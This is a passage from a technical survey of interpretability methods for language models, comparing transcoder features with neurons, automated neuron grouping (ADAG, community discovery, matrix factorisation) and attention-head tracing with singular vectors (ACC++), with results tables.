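Sort evaluations test whether someone can tell two units apart by the texts that activate them. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly introduced the method in *Interpretability Evals for Dictionary Learning* and warned that it measures only one notion of interpretability. In the version that Shabalin and Piotrowski used, a language model sees ten excerpts that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B, then decides which unit a new excerpt activates. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

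In this test, neurons matched transcoder features at their strongest activations but not over the full range. For the first comparison, the researchers took excerpts from each unit's ten strongest activations. For the second, they ranked all of a unit's recorded activations, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each.

One neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B shows what this mixing looks like. It responds to "red" but also to words such as "transparent", "visible" and "appearing". When the model translates the Russian word for "red", this neuron is active together with one that responds to colour words in general and one that responds to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". No single neuron means "red", but the combination narrows it down. A TopK transcoder had features that responded only to "red", and the decoder of one of them was approximately

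0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + two smaller terms

The cosine similarity between this sum and the decoder was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. In cases like this, a transcoder makes the graph easier to read by combining neurons. Gemma Scope's transcoder didn't combine them on the same prompt. Its graph contained only neuron features for these three neurons, and one of those features mixed "red" and "transparent", as its neuron does.

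Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) point out in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that many SAE features, too, are interpretable only when strongly active. They restricted activations to 0 or 1, which made the features more interpretable but increased reconstruction error.

Keeping only the strongest neurons involves a similar trade-off. Ye and colleagues compared four sets of units from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The automatic score measures how well a language model can predict from a description when a unit is active. For the last column, one of the researchers judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from:

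| Unit | Variance explained | Automatic score | Judged interpretable, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 100% | 0.710 | 14 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 16% | 0.772 | 18 |
| SAE features | 70% | 0.782 | 15 |
| Transcoder features | 64% | 0.790 | 27 |

Thresholding nearly closes the gap in the automatic score, but without the linear correction described above, the remaining neurons explain little of the layer's output. The automatic score also doesn't discriminate much, as neurons in a network with random weights scored 0.679. The person found transcoder features clearly easiest to interpret, but most of this advantage came from features for superficial patterns such as a particular word. The four sets had similar numbers of features for broader concepts (8 to 11).

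### Do the other features describe the model?

If many of the frequently active transcoder features are copies of neurons, the case for transcoders depends on the other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that these other features describe the model's computation, for two main reasons.

Apart from neuron features, few transcoder features recur when transcoders are trained with different random seeds. In a comparison much like Paulo and Belrose's earlier one with SAEs, about nine in ten neuron features recurred. Only about 1% of the other features did with a dictionary of a million features.

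The other reason concerns the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each coordinate of a layer's output changes in response to a small change in each coordinate of its input. Each active feature in a transcoder adds one term to the transcoder's Jacobian, the product of the feature's decoder and encoder. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while the other features alone reached about 0.05. In late layers, the top-k neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoders.

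The Jacobian only covers very small changes, and an ablation experiment on addition gave a less clear result. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same directions, 63 of them closely aligned with a neuron's output and 24 less so. Ablating the 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of training. But ablating the 63 lowered accuracy only from 94.3% to 75.2%, while ablating all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. The 24 features therefore seem to contribute to the answer, though their effect is noticeable only when the other 63 are also ablated.

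The argument from recurrence is also incomplete, because a real feature can fail to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and 20 lay in a shared plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time. The features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

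Checking whether features recur across training runs can reveal that a dictionary is meaningless even when it looks interpretable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across runs, but many scored high on automatic interpretability. Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is faithful, though, because a flaw in the training objective, like the one in Olah's toy model, could produce the same wrong feature in every run.

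The training method also affects which features recur across runs. In the TopK transcoders, the encoders of features that didn't match neurons had often stayed close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Such features will differ between runs with different starting values, whatever the model does. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned activation threshold. With 262,144 features, these had about 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 features recurred without matching a neuron, and nobody has yet explained what they represent.

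These features are the best defense of transcoders. A wide transcoder includes most of the neurons. For 93% of the neurons at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 256,000 features had a feature whose decoder matched the neuron's output direction. A wide transcoder can also add features for bigrams, "red" and other recurring patterns. On this view, a graph of transcoder features keeps the neurons that work well as units and replaces some of those that don't.

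However, a graph also needs reliable edges, and the weight of an edge depends on the encoder of the feature it leads to. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders to the neurons' effective encoders instead of random values. After training, 92% of the features had an encoder with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's, compared with 11% after random initialization. In one comparison, the reconstruction error was nearly the same, at 0.209 compared with 0.195 for random initialization. Two transcoders can thus reproduce a layer about equally well with very different encoders, and therefore different edges. This fits Paulo and Belrose's advice to treat learned features as "a pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as a list of what the model truly uses.

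## Groups of neurons as nodes

Researchers usually make a graph of hundreds of neurons readable by merging nodes with similar roles into supernodes. Lindsey and colleagues did this by hand for transcoder features, and Arora and colleagues did the same for neurons. Merging by hand can take a researcher one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), so several teams have tried to automate it.

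The natural weight for an edge between two groups is the sum of the edge weights between their members. If two neurons in one group contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron in another group, the edge between the groups has a weight of 3. But if they contribute 2 and −2, the weight is 0, and the graph shows no connection even though each neuron has a strong effect. The members of a group therefore need to have similar effects, not just respond to similar text. The groups also shouldn't be too uneven in size, because a single group with most of the neurons would hide most of the computation.

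### Attribution profiles

Arora and colleagues automated the whole process in a pipeline called *ADAG*. It starts from neuron graphs that RelP produces and gives each neuron an attribution profile, which has two parts for each prompt:

- The input attribution is how much each token of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation.
- The output contribution is how much the neuron adds to each of the five highest logits.

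For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 might get 4 of that from "Dallas" and 1 from "state", then add 0.6 to the logit of "Austin" and subtract 0.2 from that of "Texas". The input and output contributions are both calculated the same way as RelP scores, by multiplying a value by a gradient.

Most earlier descriptions of a neuron relied on the text around the tokens where it is most active and the words its output direction directly promotes. Both can miss effects between distant tokens. *ADAG* traced the strongest activations of 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B back to the input. The eight preceding tokens explained these activations well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was also at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

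These results exclude the marker that opens every text. In later layers, this marker received most of the input attribution, probably because many attention heads attend to it by default. A late neuron's profile may therefore describe only a small part of what determines its activation.

### Measuring similarity

To compare two neurons on a prompt, the pipeline computes the cosine similarity a between their input attributions and the cosine similarity c between their output contributions. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

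similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words but push the logits in opposite directions, with a = 0.9 and c = −0.5. Setting c to zero gives a similarity of 2 × 0.9 × 0 / 0.9 = 0, while the ordinary mean of 0.9 and −0.5 is 0.2. The harmonic mean is also much lower than the ordinary mean when the outputs are only weakly alike. With c = 0.1, it is 0.18 and the ordinary mean is 0.5.

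The pipeline averages these similarities over the prompts where both neurons are in the graph. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links between neurons and looks for a division into k groups that cuts few strong links. The normalised version also accounts for the total strength of each neuron's links, which discourages very uneven groups. The researchers choose k by hand.

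They compared several versions on questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, some of the results were:

| Method | Variation in group size | Silhouette score | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| k-means on the combined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

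The variation is the standard deviation of group sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The last column is the share of neuron pairs within a group that push all the logits in opposite directions.

Normalisation made a much bigger difference than the harmonic mean. Even the best silhouette scores are low, so the groups overlap a lot. The score also uses the same profiles that determined the groups, so it can't show whether the groups correspond to real steps in the computation.

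### Writing and scoring descriptions

*ADAG* labels groups much as Choi and colleagues labelled single neurons, using one language model as an explainer and another as a simulator. The explainer receives the prompts with the group's most influential tokens highlighted and writes a description. The simulator receives only the description and the unmarked prompts, and predicts a value for every token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. *ADAG* uses a similar procedure to describe the group's outputs, with the simulator predicting how much the group promotes or suppresses each possible next token.

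For comparison, a human expert described eight hand-made groups from the Dallas graph using the same evidence. The average scores for input descriptions were nearly the same (0.779 for the human and 0.774 for the model), but the model scored higher on output descriptions (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison favours the model, though, because its score is for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same simulator. The score measures how useful a description is to another language model, and people may need something different.

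### Switching groups off

With 64 groups for the whole set of capital questions, 25 groups appeared in the graph for Dallas. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the neurons of one group at a time to zero had these effects:

- Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%.
- Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.
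- Without a group that suppresses southern capitals, "Austin" rose to 98.4%.

For 22 of the 25 groups, "Austin" stayed at 94% or higher. This matches the hand-made neuron groups well, and no human had to choose which neurons to include. In another example, the model usually answers a question about Georgia with "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta". Switching off the group labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, and no other group in the table had this effect.

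The researchers also found groups that change how often the model gives harmful medical advice when their activations are scaled up or down.

For addition, the neurons were divided into 256 groups. The graph for 18 + 24 included groups with labels such as "sums near 42" and "correct even sums", which look like parts of a sensible method. But switching off or doubling any single group never changed the model's top answer. Presumably several groups support the same answer, so changing one at a time can't show how the model combines them.

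### Labels that miss a group's role

A plausible label can be a poor guide to what a group does. In Qwen3 32B, *ADAG* found a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals". Switching it off on the Dallas question reduced the probability of "Austin" to 1%, although the label suggests that the group matters for other states. The paper's text describes it as a broad group for capitals, which fits the experiment better. Labels also vary between runs of the labelling step. One group in Llama is labelled "Los Angeles California" in one of the paper's tables and "state tokens" in another.

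High description scores don't solve this problem. Patel and colleagues used a simpler method, in which a language model reads the descriptions of individual nodes and sorts the nodes into groups. They tested it mainly on transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B. On 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. On about 200 addition problems, a language model given a group's description could pick out the group's member from ten candidates 87% of the time, but only 12 of the 1,885 group labels referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to digits or symbols in the problem.

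*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) raises the further concern that the data used in such evaluations may contain structural shortcuts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out more generally that many plausible stories can explain the same behaviour after the fact.

Patel and colleagues' method also worked less well on neurons, placing only 21.6% of them in a group, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont, but the neuron graph didn't. Many neurons may have no clear meaning. The size of the neuron graphs could also explain the difference, since they were more than three times as large and so probably included more marginal nodes. Another possible reason is that the descriptions came from the texts that activate each neuron most strongly, which is the kind of evidence that attribution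 profiles are meant to improve on.

A better test of a label is whether it predicts the result of an intervention. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped cross-layer transcoder features by how they respond to a few related prompts. Then, on questions about the capitals of the 49 states other than Texas, they suppressed the groups for the original state and boosted the ones for Texas. For 40 of the 49 states, at least one combination of groups made the model answer "Austin". Hand-made groups for Texas worked for 38, and random sets of features with the same size and layers worked for none. The hand-made groups contained only 21 features, compared with 458 in the automatic groups for the same graph.

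However, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did in three of the four kinds of question that Birardi and Paulo tried. So the most convincing evidence for a label is a specific new answer, as in the Sacramento experiment. The drop in "Austin" after switching off the "Dallas Texas" neurons still needs a comparison with switching off random neurons.

### Groups that recur across prompts

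All these methods start with prompts that a researcher has chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for groups of neurons that often matter together in ordinary text. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they scored neurons at the last token by

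|activation × gradient of the log-probability of the top prediction|

and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. For example, if two neurons each appear in 1% of ten million prompts, they should appear together in about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together in 2,000, that is about 32 standard deviations above the expected number, which makes a strong link. The researchers used the Leiden algorithm to divide this network into groups, which they call communities. They ran it at six levels of granularity and pooled the results, keeping communities of up to 128 neurons.

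On new prompts, they tested each community within some or all of the layers it spans. To count as an explanation for a prompt, it had to pass three tests based on the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions:

- Zeroing the community changes the predictions substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Zeroing the other MLP neurons in those layers changes them little (at most 0.2).
- Zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers changes them substantially (at least 0.7).

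Without the last test, a community could pass the second one simply because the layers don't matter for that prompt. In the last two tests, the researchers kept a few neurons that are important on more than 20% of prompts.

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential", but without the community it predicts "crucial". On 8,000 random prompts that end in "an", zeroing six of the community's neurons, one in each of six layers, gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the always-important neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

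Other communities choose between "is" and "are" after "there", close parentheses, copy a file name from earlier in the text, or help with addition. A language model sorted the communities by function. The largest class, with 42.3% of communities, completes common phrases, and another 19.5% mainly suppress particular words. Only 2.9% deal with grammar, but they account for 15.3% of the explained prompts because grammar comes up often. Retrieval and computation make up 3.7% of communities. Most of the communities found so far therefore perform fairly simple operations rather than steps of reasoning like the one from Dallas to Texas.

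At least one community passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts. On 3.3% of prompts, a single community explained at least twelve layers. As a control, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. In a smaller experiment, the shuffled communities passed the tests on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Since shuffled communities sometimes pass too, passing on some prompts doesn't prove that a community's neurons belong together.

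The explanations counted in this coverage are also partial, because the attention heads and the MLP neurons in all other layers keep working during the tests. The method includes only neurons at the last token, so it can't find a mechanism that reads two numbers at earlier positions and adds them at the end. It may also miss behaviours that are rare in the data, so the 10.3% isn't an upper limit on what small groups of neurons can explain.

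### Factorising neuron activations

Clustering assigns each neuron to one group, but a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, allow for this by using semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They record the activations of an MLP layer's neurons on many tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

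A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted group of neurons. The entries of Y measure how strongly each feature is present at each token. Features can only add to each other, which encourages each one to represent a recognisable part of the activations. The method keeps the groups small by setting all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and two features, "Monday" = (2, 1, 0) and "Saturday" = (2, 0, 1). If "Monday" has strength 3 on a token and "Saturday" has strength 0, the token's activations are (6, 3, 0). The first neuron belongs to both features, so it can represent what the two days have in common.

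Shafran and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The features for the seven days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others.

Shafran and colleagues also compared their features with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The factorised features detected the concepts in their descriptions about as well as large public SAEs did, and better than SAEs with the same number of features and training data. They also steered the model's text towards a concept better than both kinds of SAE. However, Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features per layer. A small set may consist mostly of broad concepts, which could be easier to steer towards than random features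 from a large SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons at large scale are still limited. Shafran and colleagues also analysed each layer separately and didn't connect the features into a graph, so there is no evidence yet about how good the edges would be.

### What happens inside a group

Grouping several neurons into one node hides how they work together. The neurons in the "an" community are partly interchangeable, and removing any one of them has almost no effect on the prompts where the community works. The strongest neuron recovers most of the behaviour by itself, but two of the others can replace it. In the copying community, by contrast, removing one of the seven neurons raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Some communities may also contain several successive steps of a computation, and a graph that shows such a community as one node would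 leave out the steps it was supposed to explain.

The number of groups determines which of these details the graph shows. *ADAG* can have separate nodes for many individual states with 64 groups, but with 16 it would have to combine states, and the step through Texas might disappear. There may be no single right number. When Shafran and colleagues factorised their features again with fewer groups, individual days merged into the weekend and parts of the working week, and then into a general feature for days. Shilov and colleagues covered 5.7% of prompts with their best single level of granularity and 10.3% with all six, so a single-level graph is likely to be too coarse for some behaviours and too fine for others.

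## Directions that attention heads read

Graphs of neurons, like most graphs of transcoder features, hold the attention weights fixed, so they can't show why a head attended to a particular token. Kamath and colleagues explained attention scores with pairs of SAE features, but they needed trained SAEs for every layer. Researchers at Boston University take the directions from the head's own weights instead, which requires no training.

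The nodes of their graphs are whole attention heads and MLP layers, and most of the meaning is in the edges. Each edge is a signal, which is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along a direction a head reads. This signal causes the head to attend to a particular token.

### Splitting an attention score into channels

In a head's score for attending from position i to position j, the query and key matrices always act together, so one matrix Ω can stand for both (leaving aside the division by √d):

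score = xᵢ Ω xⱼᵀ, where Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in the stream at either position while the other stays fixed. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to break up a matrix, writes Ω as

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, and so do v₁, v₂ and so on. The σs are non-negative numbers called singular values. The score becomes

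score = Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) × σₖ × (xⱼ · vₖ)

If the stream at the query position has a component of 2 along u₁, the stream at the key position has a component of 1 along v₁, and σ₁ is 1.5, this term adds 3 to the score. If either component is zero, the term adds nothing. Each pair of directions is therefore a possible channel through which an earlier part of the model can influence the head, by writing along uₖ at the query position or vₖ at the key position. In GPT-2 small, Ω has 768 rows and columns, but a head has only 64 channels because its queries and keys have 64 coordinates.

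Attention depends on both the query and the key, so a strong reading on one side can have no effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits weights into pieces that can span several heads, describes a query piece that is strongly active on forms of "be" but often has no effect, because it needs a matching key piece to be active earlier in the text.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used SVD to predict known interactions between heads from the weights alone. The channels that matter depend on the prompt, so in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) computed the terms of the score on particular sentences from the indirect-object task. Their method, sparse attention decomposition, treats the largest set of terms that add up to zero or less as noise and the rest as signal. For example, if the terms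 are 6, 2, 1.5, 1, −0.5 and −2, the last four add up to zero and the first two are the signal. In GPT-2 small, usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three.

### From ACC to ACC++

Franco and Crovella (2025) used this observation to build a tracing method, ACC, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. ACC looks for a few earlier components and a few directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written along those directions.

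The softmax makes this difficult because a token's weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens. ACC replaces the weight with "relative attention", the token's score minus the average score of the others. This is linear, so it is easy to divide among components, but it counts every other token's score equally. Suppose the scores are 4, 3 and −5. Raising the −5 to −2 lowers the first token's relative attention from 5 to 3.5, but its weight stays at about 0.73. ACC could therefore credit a component for lowering the score of a token that already received almost no attention.

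Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced an improved version, ACC++, which works with the real softmax. It goes as follows:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions, such as a name mover head that attends from the last word to "Mary".
2. Split the residual stream at the query position into the outputs of all earlier components (the embedding, the heads and the MLP layers).
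3. Project each output onto each of the head's u directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, 118 components and 64 directions give 7,552 candidates.
4. Score each candidate by its effect on the head's attention weight after the softmax.
5. Remove the candidates from the highest score down, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.
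6. Do the same at the key side with the v directions.
7. Repeat the procedure for the heads that sent the signals, and continue upstream until no heads remain.

The trace starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. ACC chose directions and components separately, so each component's signal could cover many directions. In ACC++, most signals use only one direction.

To see why step 4 needs the softmax, suppose a head's scores for three tokens are 4, 1 and 1, which gives the first token a weight of 0.91. If a candidate adds 3 to only the first score, removing it leaves 1, 1 and 1, and the weight falls to 0.33. If a candidate adds 3 to all three scores, removing it leaves 1, −2 and −2, and the weight stays at 0.91.

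ACC++ handles this with integrated gradients, the method that Arora and colleagues tested for neurons. It scales all the scores up from zero together and averages the gradient along the way. If a candidate contributes cⱼ to the score of token j, its effect on the weight of token s is

average over t from 0 to 1 of pₛ(t) × (cₛ − Σⱼ pⱼ(t) cⱼ)

where pⱼ(t) is the weight of token j when every score is multiplied by t. Suppose the scores 4, 1 and 1 come from two candidates, one contributing 3, 0 and 0 and the other 1, 1 and 1. The first candidate gets a score of 0.58, which is the whole rise from 0.33 to 0.91, and the second gets zero.

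Removing candidates cumulatively also helps with redundancy. Suppose two components each add 3 to the first token's score, and all other contributions are zero. Removing one lowers the weight only from 0.995 to 0.91, so a test that removes one component at a time could miss both. ACC++ then removes the second as well, and the weight drops to 0.33. However, it stops once the weight falls below the threshold, so it can leave out further components that push the same way. It also computes the candidates' scores only once, so it may not find the smallest possible set.

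The threshold is k/n, where n is the number of tokens the head can attend to and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With k = 2.5 and 16 tokens, the threshold is about 0.16. Franco and colleagues chose this range for k based on the distribution of attention weights in their models, and describe it as a heuristic. A lower k gives larger graphs.

Many models, including Pythia and Gemma, also rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, which would normally require a different Ω for every distance between two tokens. ACC++ applies the rotation to the streams instead, so one SVD per head is enough. The total score is still exact, but its division into channels depends on absolute position. Moving a sentence ten tokens later can change the individual terms without changing their sum.

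### Graph size

ACC++ graphs have between 50% and 99% fewer edges than ACC graphs. These are some of the averages per prompt:

| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
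| Gender pronouns, Gemma 2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

In the last task, the model chooses between "he" and "she". A trace needs only one forward pass and no contrasting prompts. It takes 5 to 10 seconds on ordinary processors for the small models and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma.

The smaller graphs matched published circuits about as well as ACC and several patching methods did, although Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov showed that such overlap is a poor test. Stronger evidence is that ablating the signals changed performance on the indirect-object task more than ablating random signals did. The ablations barely altered the residual stream, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original. These experiments show that the signals matter, but not that they are sufficient, because they don't include a faithfulness score for the model with everything outside the graph ablated.

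### Describing the signals

A direction on the query side is hard to interpret without the direction it matches on the key side, so Franco and colleagues paired each signal with the direction on the other side that gives the highest score. They then searched 10,000 texts for the token pairs with the largest product of the two readings. A language model wrote a description based on the 40 best examples, and a second model judged whether the description fitted each of 20 top examples and 20 random ones.

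They counted a signal as interpretable if the second model accepted the description significantly more often for the top examples than for the random ones:

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 13,406 | 15,316 | 22,223 |
| Interpretable | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Median accuracy of the descriptions | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

SAE features had a median accuracy of 0.76 in an earlier study with a similar procedure, where guessing would give 0.5. The signals come fairly close to SAE features in GPT-2 but not in Gemma, the largest and most recent of the three models. All the signals came from 100 indirect-object prompts, so the shares could differ on other text.

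The threshold for calling a signal "interpretable" is also low. The median recall for GPT-2 was 0.85, so a typical description fitted 17 of the 20 top examples. The accuracy of 0.70 implies that it also fitted about 9 of the 20 random ones. By the same calculation, a typical description for Gemma fitted 16 top examples and 12 random ones. Many descriptions must therefore be too broad to explain much about what the signal does.

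### The Dallas prompt

Franco and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Signals from the embedding of "Dallas" already identify the city. Attention heads carry information about "state" to "containing" and then to "Dallas". The labels on this path describe completing phrases and predictable continuations. Head 16.3 (head 3 in layer 16) connects "is" with "capital".

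Next, MLP layer 17 writes a signal at "is", labelled as geographic associations, that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas". This head moves "Austin" to the last position, and two MLP layers and another head strengthen it.

Unlike the graphs of features and neurons, this trace shows which heads are involved and a reason that head 18.5 attends to "Dallas". But the account of the trace doesn't mention Texas. Either earlier layers had already computed "Austin" at the position of "Dallas", or head 18.5 turned information about Dallas or Texas into "Austin" as it copied it. ACC++ can't distinguish these possibilities because its edges explain where a head attends but not how the copied information was computed. It also doesn't trace why an MLP layer wrote a signal, so it doesn't explain why MLP layer 17 starts the search for a place.

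The figure simplifies the full graph. Gemini wrote the labels, and Claude helped pick out the main paths. No interventions on this prompt test whether the path through head 18.5 works as described, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Circuits that depend on the wording

Tracing is quick enough to compare the circuits of thousands of prompts. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 indirect-object sentences with 15 wordings and two orders of the names. The right answer is the first name in the sentence about Mary and John at the store, and the second name when the sentence begins "When John and Mary". They described each circuit as a set of edges with their singular directions and clustered the circuits by how much these sets overlap.

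GPT-2's circuits fell into two clusters, one for each order of the names, and the wording had little effect. Pythia's circuits clustered mostly by wording. Gemma's did not separate cleanly by either property. The groups were also easier to separate using edges and directions than using nodes alone, so a graph that shows only which heads take part would hide some of these differences.

In GPT-2, head 9.9, a name mover in Wang and colleagues' circuit, takes part in both clusters but receives different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at the last word, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". The texts that most strongly activate this signal include code with pairs such as "a1, a2" and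 "ballX, ballY". When the answer is the first name, the labels describe more general cues about sentence structure.

This fits with what Wang and colleagues found, that the name movers depend mainly on information about position rather than on the name itself. It also adds a detail that their single circuit for the task couldn't show. The comparison uses one representative sentence per cluster, so the labels may not describe every sentence in that cluster.

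Another experiment used 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same heads and MLP layers in every language, but some signals were specific to a language. Its circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. Related languages had more similar circuits. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their distance in syntax (0.83) and in the language family tree (0.88). Gemma gave similar correlations, but there are only six pairs of languages, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

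A translation example shows more directly how signals can connect two languages. The prompt is an English sentence about Mary giving someone a book and a card, followed by its French translation up to "une", just before the word for "card". Gemma gives "carte" a probability of 99%, compared with about 8% without the English sentence. In the trace for "carte", two heads attend from "une" to "card" and supply about 19% of the direct contributions to the logit. Neither head appears in the trace for the second most likely word, "lettre".

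### Learning which directions to keep

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied SVD more widely. Besides the query-key matrix of each head in GPT-2 small, they split its combined value and output matrix, and the input and output matrices of the MLP layers. They then learned a mask m between 0 and 1 for every direction by minimising

KL divergence from the full model's predictions + λ × (sum of all the masks)

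The second term pushes masks towards zero, so only directions that help reproduce the predictions should remain. For most of the matrices, activations from a contrasting input replace whatever the mask removes.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 0.33 |
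| Gender pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The learned directions reproduced the model better than the same number of random directions or directions with the largest singular values. But the exact-match score of 0.33 for Greater-Than suggests that the masked model often behaves differently from the original. As in the earlier work on edges, training a mask may also put together a mechanism the full model doesn't use.

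Ahmad and colleagues found that the directions in head 9.6, another name mover, have different roles. One separates names such as "Mary" from actions such as "gave". Another responds to names, more strongly at their first mention. The direction with the largest singular value responds almost only to the first token of the text. In the gender-pronoun task, scaling directions for "he" and "she" was enough to switch the model's choice.

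This is good evidence that a whole head can be too coarse a unit. However, the method analyses each matrix separately and doesn't connect the directions into a graph. It also learns one mask per task, while ACC++ traces each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for using singular vectors and that the causal role of each direction is still unclear.

### Are singular vectors the right directions?

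SVD produces perpendicular directions, whether or not the concepts are arranged that way. Suppose a head reads two concepts whose directions are 60 degrees apart, weights them equally and pairs each with one of two perpendicular directions on the key side. The first singular vector on the query side then lies halfway between the two concepts, 30 degrees from each, and the second is perpendicular to the first. Neither vector matches a concept, and a token with only one of the concepts activates both channels. If the concepts are perpendicular but equally weighted, the singular values are equal and SVD doesn't determine a unique pair of directions.

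Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when these directions match features. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition from Elhage, Hume and colleagues and trained it to attend when one chosen feature was present at the query position and another at the key position. The head's top singular vectors lined up with these two features. They also proved that, for a single pair, the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors are versions of the features corrected for correlations among all of them. When they made the features about as uneven as SAE features in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the singular vectors and the features was still above 0.75.

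The matches were also good with 20 pairs of features, because training made the features that the head reads perpendicular to each other. It is less clear that this could happen in a language model, where many heads read the same residual stream and may need different features to be perpendicular. Each pair also had a different target score, which avoids the problem of equal singular values.

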